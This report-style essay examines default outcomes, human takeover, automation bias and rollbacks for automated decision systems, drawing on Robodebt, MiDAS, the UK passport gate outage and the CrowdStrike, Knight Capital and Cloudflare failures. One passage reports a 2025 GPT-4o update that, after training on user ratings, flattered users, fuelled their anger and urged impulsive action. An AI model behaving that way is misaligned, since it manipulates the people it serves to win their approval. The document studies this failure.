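Choosing a default by its average cost can justify treating a few people very badly to save a little money on everybody else. The deployer should therefore rule out unlawful defaults before it compares costs. For example, it is wrong to punish someone for fraud without evidence, however much money that saves.

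Postponing a decision has the same effect as refusing once a deadline passes. A visa to attend a funeral is useless after the funeral, and an employer that fills a vacancy on Friday has rejected everyone who was still waiting. Deployers often know these dates in advance, so they can record them with each case and set a different default for cases close to their deadline. An employer might interview every remaining applicant who meets the published minimum requirements.

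A default can also burden the same people repeatedly. Automated passport gates at British airports use facial recognition, and travellers they reject go to an officer. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), a report by the UK's chief inspector of borders, found that many of these referrals resulted from old applications to stay in the country, particularly by EU nationals. Some applicants had since received permission, but the Home Office had not updated its records. A few minutes with an officer is a small burden, but these travellers may face it every time they land.

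### How Article 22 of the GDPR limits the choice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

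Article 22 of the GDPR applies to fixed rules as well as neural networks. If a bank's credit model fails and a published rule about income takes over, with nobody reviewing the results, the decisions are still fully automated. The bank therefore needs an exception for them too, and staff who can reconsider a case on request. Article 22 also covers refusing everyone automatically, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a fully automated decision. A short postponement probably falls outside Article 22, but one that outlasts a deadline may affect the person as much as a refusal.

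A backup score from another company may also count as a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments were still negotiating in May, according to the Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

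### Robodebt

Two of the best-documented harmful defaults come from benefit systems that used fixed rules instead of a learned model. These cases are still relevant because much of the harm came from what happened when a person did not reply, and a provider could attach the same default to a learned model.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for past overpayments of benefits. It compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared each fortnight. Recipients had to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the yearly figure, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the period and calculated a debt. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

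Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system would count A$500 as her earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits, and would require her to repay money she had been entitled to.

The department sent its request for an explanation to the addresses in its records, which could be years out of date, so many people were bound to miss it. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had a debt based on averaging.

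The department's earlier procedure had a safer default. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide exact figures before the department claimed a debt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year this way, whereas Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week after September 2016. A fail-safe version of Robodebt would have treated a recipient's silence as missing evidence, created no debt and passed the largest discrepancies to an officer.

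This default would have protected people who did not reply, but not those who confirmed the yearly figure without any warning that the system would average it. A technical requirement for fail-safe plans would probably not have led anyone to adopt even this default. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. A runtime monitor would not have detected a fault, because the system was averaging incomes as its designers intended. Canada's requirement for a contingency plan would not have helped, since it applies when a system is unavailable. Government lawyers had already raised concerns in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income, but the government gave up averaging only after two recipients had taken it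 to the Federal Court.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and, from October 2013 to August 2015, let it decide cases automatically. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy in their records. They had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system determined that they had intentionally misled the agency.

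Some of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, according to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A finding of fraud added a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount, which the state could collect from tax refunds and wages. One claimant faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

The agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made by itself. The often-quoted figure of 93%, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only some of the cases. Most of the people concerned had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, a difference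 MiDAS had no means of detecting.

If 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, finding fraud by default would do less harm than not finding it only if leaving one fraud unpunished were nearly six times as bad as punishing one innocent person. Criminal courts usually treat punishing an innocent person as the worse mistake.

A fail-safe default would have handled the overpayment separately from the accusation of fraud. If a questionnaire went unanswered, the agency could have tried another address or telephoned. It could then have asked for the overpaid amount back if the employer's records supported the claim, and left any finding of fraud to an examiner with evidence of intent.

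This would have protected people who never saw the questionnaire, but not everyone who answered it. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant denied intentionally giving false information. As with Robodebt, the normal mode was unsafe, so a better fallback could have prevented only part of the harm.

Passing the cases to staff was not enough either. Staff could make the findings themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the computer. As a backup, a person who applies the machine's rules is equivalent to another copy of the same software. The agency also reversed 44% of the 22,589 fraud findings in cases that had gone to an investigator. The lower rate suggests that investigators caught some of the mistakes, although their cases may have differed from the rest. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified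 by a computer.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their own cases violated clearly established law.

### The UK border gates

When the British passport gates malfunctioned in May 2024, the border force made people wait and checked them by hand. That was a better default than letting everyone through, which could have admitted people on a watchlist, or refusing everyone, which would have stranded thousands of travellers with the right to enter.

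The fault began at 7.44 pm on 7 May, when part of the Home Office's network ran out of capacity. The minister who answered questions in the House of Lords (2024) said the fault disabled the staffed passport desks as well as the gates. Officers switched to laptops that worked without the network and checked names against the Warnings Index, a watchlist. The backup procedure began within an hour, and many passengers waited two to three hours (House of Commons, *Passport e-Gates Network Outage*, 2024). Service returned after midnight.

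The staffed desks failed as a backup for the gates because they depended on the same network, while the laptops worked without it. Anyone planning a manual fallback for a credit or benefits system should therefore check whether staff can still open the files when the main system is down.

The minister told the Commons that officers had maintained all security checks. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the Home Office declined to comment on operational matters in its written answer to a request for the investigation report (*Immigration Controls*, 2024).

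The procedure would also probably work less well on a busy day. One member of the Lords pointed out that the fault had occurred on a midweek evening in early May, when few people were travelling. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) describes long queues during the pandemic, when passenger numbers were far below normal but officers had to check every passenger by hand. More people are also coming to rely on the gates. In July 2026, the UK government (2026) opened them to accompanied children aged eight and over, and it expects this to make 1.5 million more children eligible over the following year.

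### Undoing a wrong decision

Even a well-chosen default will be wrong for some people, and the deployer can only correct the cases it can find. The deployer therefore needs a record for each case of which mode or rule produced the decision, what data was used and what consequences followed. MiDAS marked automatic steps with the word "batch", but an agency witness still attributed one claimant's fraud findings to an examiner, even though the file had "batch" beside the final steps, which had taken only seconds. A log also needs to distinguish between a person who opened a file and a person who made the decision.

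The deployer should suspend the consequences while it checks the decision. Michigan agreed to do this in a settlement, but only after years of collecting penalties. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency neither start nor continue recovering a debt that is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Suspension matters most when many people appeal at once, because somebody whose wages the state is taking cannot easily wait for a backlog to clear. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

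A new decision is little use if it applies the same rule as the old one. It should also cover everyone the rule affected. An Australian tribunal set aside a number of Robodebt debts because income averaging could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging other people's incomes.

Relying on people to appeal also leaves out those who do not know about the decision. In *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2022), a woman said she never received the agency's notices, dated May 2014, and learned of the accusation in 2016. The agency reviewed her case in 2017, saw no basis to reconsider, and rejected her protest in 2018 as too late. She won in 2022, but on the ground that the agency had used the wrong kind of decision. If a deployer knows that a default was faulty, it should reopen the cases itself and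 waive the time limits.

Finally, the people concerned have to hear about the correction, and if the first notice didn't reach them, another sent to the same address may not either. In 2016, a letter about one claimant's new decision came back to the Michigan agency as undeliverable. The state refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, but about 500 still had not claimed their money in early 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A deployer could try to reach people by telephone, through employers' records or through the bank account into which it used to pay the benefit.

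Even large refunds can come too late. Australia repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of those affected by MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024). One claimant, whose debts included the state's demand, filed for bankruptcy about four months before the agency issued a new decision in her case. Returning the money does not remove a bankruptcy from a credit record, so the deployer also has to notify credit agencies, courts and anyone else who acted on the original decision.

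## Can people take over when the AI fails?

British border officers could take over from the passport gates because they had working laptops and few passengers to check. Many plans for high-risk AI also rely on people to take over. A person is the easiest backup to write into a plan, since the organisation often still employs people who used to do the work and the AI Act already requires human oversight. People can also handle situations that no rule covers.

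People can take over from a failed AI system only if six conditions hold at once. Somebody has to notice the failure or receive an alert. That person needs time to act, the right information, the skill to do the job without the model and the authority to overrule it. Enough such people also have to be available. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74% of the time.

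### Warning, time and authority

People may never be warned that they need to take over. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a system can detect that it is very uncertain and still not hand over control, because it has no mechanism for doing so. Even with such a mechanism, detectors and confidence thresholds miss many errors.

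The time people need to take over varies widely. In a driving simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from the automation when nothing was urgent. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. A design based on the average driver gives slower drivers too little time, so the car also needs a fallback that works if nobody responds.

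A person reviewing loan applications has minutes instead of seconds to step in, but may lack the authority to act. The EDPS points out that staff may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Its examples include the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

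### How many people a backup needs

The bank's detector of unfamiliar cases flagged 1,085 of 10,000 cases a day, most of them by mistake. If each takes a reviewer ten minutes, the bank needs about 181 hours of review a day, or 23 full-time reviewers, before allowing for idle time, meetings or sick leave.

Suppose a faulty data feed doubles the referrals for five days. The 23 reviewers can complete 1,104 cases a day, but 2,170 arrive, so the backlog grows to 5,330 cases. Once referrals return to normal, the team can clear only 19 backlogged cases a day, so catching up takes 281 working days.

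In general, let $\lambda$ be the normal number of referrals a day and $C$ the number the team can complete. If referrals double for $D$ days and $C$ is between $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$, clearing the backlog afterwards takes

$$\frac{D(2\lambda - C)}{C - \lambda}$$

days. The result becomes enormous as $C$ approaches $\lambda$, which is where an organisation ends up if it hires just enough people for a normal day.

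| Reviewers | Share of time busy on a normal day | Backlog after five days of doubled referrals | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 98% | 5,330 | 281 |
| 26 | 87% | 4,610 | 28 |
| 30 | 75% | 3,650 | 10 |
| 46 | 49% | None | None |

Three extra reviewers help greatly after the disturbance but little during it. No realistic reserve covers a complete failure. If the bank switches the model off, it would need 209 reviewers to handle all 10,000 cases. The existing 23 could handle about 11% of them, so the bank needs a default outcome for the rest.

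The team could also keep up with doubled referrals by spending five minutes on each case instead of ten. The backlog would then disappear from the statistics, but the reviews would probably get worse.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date.

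In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did with the software off. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for everything. They also found that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen without any real decline if those centres had a few good months by chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

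The detailed results give further reason for doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found earlier without help. Different patients or a heavier workload could easily explain the difference. Most of the overall fall of 6 percentage points also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If they had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points.

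Budzyń and colleagues play down other effects of time, arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a period. The same argument counts against a loss of skill. If the software did cause the fall, the doctors probably became less attentive rather than less able, which is one of the explanations the researchers suggest.

A letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposes the term "skill reallocation" to describe how doctors may practise spotting adenomas less and put the effort into other parts of the examination. That may be harmless until the software fails. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team says its study raises hypotheses that need proper trials.

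A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their lasting gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

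The two studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and did their final examinations over months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That is only partly reassuring for a backup, because staff who take over from a failed model are on their first day without it. A two-week dip would hardly show in the Norwegian figures, but it could last longer than the outage.

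Detection without the software also did not decline over three years in a Japanese study by Okumura and others. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the group without the software. An employer that tracks only the overall detection rate could miss a change in what its doctors find.

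### Do reviewers make the same mistakes as the model?

A person working alone is a fairly diverse backup for an AI model, because people's errors correlate less with a model's errors than another model's do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people with two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, on test items about AI safety. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between the two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested the detection of synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models.

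These correlations are still far from zero. In the AI safety test, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of all items but, based on the published totals, on only about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. A bank that tests its reviewers on ordinary cases would therefore overestimate how many of the model's errors they can correct. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals have clinicians and the model assess the same cases to measure how much their errors overlap. It notes that the lesions radiologists find difficult on mammograms are also difficult for AI.

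Most reviewers see the model's answer before they decide, which can make their errors much more like the model's. The tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong, so as a backup they would have caught about one in five of its errors. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

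Junior doctors were also the most vulnerable in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct, but in 67.3% when it was wrong. This is a concern for any plan that relies on calling in less experienced staff.

Other experiments found much weaker automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a test with pathologists, found it in about 7% of cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found it in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Too much distrust also weakens a system, because people then replace correct answers with wrong ones.

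Part of the difference may be because the pathologists had made their own assessment before they saw the software's. They were reluctant to abandon it even when it was wrong. Time pressure did not make them give in to the software's wrong answers more often. It may have moved their answers further towards the wrong one when they did give in, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A form that lets a loan officer accept the model's recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to overrule it will probably have the same effect. A better model may also lead people to correct fewer wrong suggestions. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to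 pay attention as the AI improves, and that a less accurate AI can sometimes give better results overall.

In the most relevant experiment on hiring and credit, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases and rejected it in the rest, whichever AI gave it. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching the model's errors. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

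### Who has to provide the people?

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in some measures, such as a stop button, and identify others for the deployer to carry out. The overseers must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not protect them from it.

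The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

Neither article specifies how many overseers there must be, how quickly they must respond or whether they must be able to do the work without the system. The duty to suspend makes this gap serious. A bank that suspends its model is left with 23 reviewers for 10,000 cases a day, so it has a strong motive to conclude that there is no risk.

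The provider can close part of the gap, because deployers must follow its instructions for use. Those instructions could require, for example, one reviewer for every 40 referrals a day. A deployer might object that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources, but a maximum waiting time would be harder to dispute because the deployer could choose how to meet it. The provider should also ask for data on waiting times and missed errors before counting the deployer's staff as a backup, because it has no other way of knowing whether that backup works.

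Adding a human reviewer does not exempt anyone from these duties. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

### Keeping the human backup usable

Regular practice without the AI is the most popular remedy for skill loss. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, as does *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation. Neither cites a trial showing that it works. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, because its doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, far more practice than any employer is likely to schedule. If the software caused their decline, that much practice did not prevent it. Practice sessions are still worthwhile because they test how well people work without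 the AI before they have to. Van de Sande and colleagues sensibly advise hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately.

Blind review, in which a person decides before seeing the model's answer, has better support, although the evidence is indirect. When people work alone, their errors overlap less with a model's, and the pathologists who judged first seldom gave in to wrong advice. The AI Act requires something similar for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Two reviewers who both start from the model's answer may repeat its mistake, so the second should not see it. A blind second review of every flagged case would double the bank's workload, but reviewing a random 5% sample would take only about nine hours a day.

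The case for rotating reviewers and capping their workload rests mainly on expert advice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends moving staff between tasks so that they do not review mechanically, and limiting each person's workload per shift. Rotation takes few resources, and it can double as practice if some tasks involve deciding cases without the model. A cap protects the quality of each review, which fits the finding that people correct fewer errors when corrections take more effort, but it lengthens the queue. If the bank limits its 23 reviewers to 40 cases a day each, 165 flagged cases are left over even on a normal day, and the bank has to decide in advance what happens to them.

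The EDPS also suggests inserting deliberate errors into the work to see whether staff notice, provided this affects no real person. The bank would then know what share of the model's mistakes its reviewers catch, which few organisations know. The EDPS further recommends that staff be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Without that protection, a reviewer who sees the same error ten times in a morning may correct each file but never report the pattern.

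Of these remedies, only reserve staff directly shorten the queue, though the case for them rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. With 30 reviewers, the bank would clear the backlog in ten days instead of 281. On a normal day, those 30 would have time for about 355 more cases than the detector refers. The bank could use that time for blind reviews, deliberate errors and practice without the model, then drop all three as soon as referrals rise. The reserve staff would then already have done the work that week.

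## Can an earlier version or another supplier's model serve as the backup?

If the bank switched off its model, even a team of 30 reviewers could decide only about 14% of the daily cases, while another model could handle all of them. The bank could go back to last month's version, if it still has it, or buy access to a second supplier's model. A rollback is a return to an earlier version of a model, its code or its configuration.

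Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if an update caused the problem. If the bank's model has become worse because a recession has changed who applies for loans, last month's version will probably be no better. The bank therefore has to find out whether the problem began with the update, which is much easier if it released the update gradually.

### The steps of a careful update

The provider first tests the new version offline, on labelled past cases. Next comes a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives live inputs alongside the current one but nobody acts on its outputs. In a staged release, the new version then handles a small share of real decisions, perhaps 1%. The provider increases that share in steps and returns to the earlier version if the results breach preset limits, such as a maximum error rate. After the full release, the provider keeps the earlier version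 in case it needs to switch back.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Mistakes on the kinds of case the provider has collected | Mistakes on new kinds of case, and faults in the surrounding system |
| Shadow deployment | Crashes, delays and disagreements with the current version on live inputs | The consequences of acting on the new version's outputs |
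| Staged release | Consequences for a small group | Rare failures, slow harm and problems that need many users at once |
| Full release | Rare failures and effects of scale | The cause of a problem, if no cases remain on the old version for comparison |
| Return to the earlier version | Whether the update caused the problem | Why the problem continues, if it does |

A shadow model's outputs are not acted on, so nobody can observe their consequences. If the shadow model would have approved a loan that the current model refused, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A shadow controller for a robot arm is also tested only in the positions that the current controller moves the arm into, although its own commands might have moved the arm into different ones.

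Shadow deployment is still an efficient way to compare two versions, because both judge the same cases. Suppose the old model is wrong in 5% of the bank's 10,000 daily cases and the new one in 4%, and that the new model corrects 250 of the old one's 500 mistakes but makes 150 new ones. Because the decisions are yes or no, the versions disagree on exactly 400 cases, and the bank needs to check only those. On the other 9,600, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. A split of 250 to 150 is far too uneven to be chance. The check takes about 67 hours, little more than the spare time that 30 reviewers have in one day. A staged release with 100 cases a day would need over a month for a good chance of detecting the same improvement.

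### Cases that only the old model gets right

The update in this example lowers the error rate by a fifth, but it also turns a right decision into a wrong one for 150 applicants a day. Researchers sometimes call these cases negative flips. The overall error rate doesn't show them, and the applicants affected may have something in common. If 100 of them are self-employed, the update has made the service much worse for self-employed applicants. Reviewers may also miss the new mistakes, because they have learned where the old model tends to go wrong and look there. The bank should therefore read through the negative flips before it releases the update.

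A rollback would correct those 150 decisions but bring back 250 other mistakes, so it makes sense only if the 150 mistakes it removes do more harm than the 250 it restores. The bank could instead keep the old model running in the background and send every disagreement to a reviewer. This would require 400 extra reviews a day and expose 150 of the new model's 400 daily mistakes. Reviewers would not see the new model's remaining 250 mistakes, because the old model makes them too.

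### How many cases are enough?

A staged release without a single failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ cases without a failure, the provider can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

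Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. If the first stage gives the new version 100 cases a day, it will take 300 days to reach that number. Raising the rate to 1,000 cases a day shortens this to 30 days, but ten times as many people each day depend on a version not yet known to be safe.

Few providers will wait 300 days, but a shorter first stage is still useful, mainly because it limits the harm from common failures that take time to notice. Suppose an update wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, and ten days pass before enough of them complain for the provider to notice. If the first stage handles 100 cases a day, 50 people are wrongly refused, compared with 5,000 after a full release.

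The bank also needs to choose carefully the limits that stop a release. If it tests each day's results separately, and a good update has a 5% chance of breaching the limit each day, that update has a 64% chance of breaching it at least once in 20 days. A false alarm does little harm while the old version still handles 99% of cases, so the bank can set a fairly sensitive limit at first.

The $3/n$ rule assumes that somebody notices every failure and that future cases will resemble past ones. Two well-known updates failed because one of these assumptions was false.

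### Tests that could not show the fault

On 19 July 2024, after several successful releases, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. Its software watches for attacks and regularly receives new detection rules, which are separate from the company's AI models. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule could refer to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. In the tests and the first releases, the rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. A new rule on 19 July required a particular value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

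Even a thousand more releases like the earlier ones would not have revealed the fault. The program that checked new rules missed it too, because it was also written on the assumption that there were 21 inputs. A staged release would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, but CrowdStrike did not yet stage releases of these files.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that many were stuck in a loop of restarting and crashing. Withdrawing the file did not repair those computers. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were online again.

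CrowdStrike has since started releasing new rules in stages, with a waiting period after each stage, and letting customers choose when to receive them. It now tests every input with specific values, and the software checks how many inputs exist before it reads one. The company also hired two outside firms to review the code.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, but none of its tests before release measured sycophancy. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline test results generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI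 still released it.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge how the trial had gone. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model then does better in a trial that counts those ratings. A larger trial would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. A bank could make the same mistake if it trained a model on its reviewers' decisions and then judged the update by how rarely they overruled it.

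The release began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

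### Why going back can fail

OpenAI still had a previous version that worked with the rest of its service. Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, had no such version, and its attempt to remove an update made its losses worse, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. From 27 July 2012, it copied the code to the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated the old function. When orders for the new service arrived on 1 August, the flag activated the old function on the eighth server.

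The old function had once stopped trading when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the rest, so the server kept sending orders without end. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started to run the old function too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

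Knight had rolled back the code but not the orders, and nobody had tested that combination. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been the safe state, but staff had no procedure for deciding when to do it. Copying the code in stages had not helped, because the new service only started on 1 August. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Under the SEC order, Knight agreed to have an independent consultant review its software releases, trading limits and incident response.

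Learned systems have more parts that can become mismatched in this way. Suppose the bank approves loans that score above 0.80. A new model gives everyone lower scores, so the bank lowers the threshold to 0.70. If it later restores the old model but not the old threshold, it will approve many applicants it meant to refuse. A prompt rewritten for the new model or a database field whose format has changed can cause the same problem.

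An earlier version of a model may no longer work properly with another supplier's system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with models from several suppliers. One model rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first supplier recalibrates its model, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. If the hospital then adjusts the alarms to the new ratings, a later rollback of the first model would create another mismatch. A provider should therefore store the model, prompts, thresholds and input formats as one package, and test restoring it together with the systems that depend on it.

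An older version can also share the fault. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The model needs a file listing its input features, which is refreshed across the network every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, pushing it over the limit of 200 features (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that routes traffic failed instead of rejecting the file, and many websites were unreachable for about three hours.

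Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of the routing software at the time, and the file affected both versions. The new version returned error pages. The old one kept traffic flowing but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people. The old version was the better fallback for most customers, but it failed without reporting an error.

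The database change went out gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers suspected an attack. Releasing one component in stages gives little protection if its output goes to everyone at once. The engineers eventually stopped new files from being produced and restored an earlier one. Restoring only an earlier model would probably not have helped, because the next bad file would have arrived within minutes.

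Cloudflare had a second global outage on 5 December 2025. The company says that by May 2026 it was releasing most configuration changes in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Software that cannot read a new file now keeps using the last good one. If there is none, the bot model fails open and lets all traffic through. More than 200 staff practised emergency procedures in April.

Cloudflare now releases updates to non-paying customers first in part of its network. This is reasonable for websites, but a benefits office should not test each update first on the claimants least able to complain, because they would bear most of the mistakes and report few of them.

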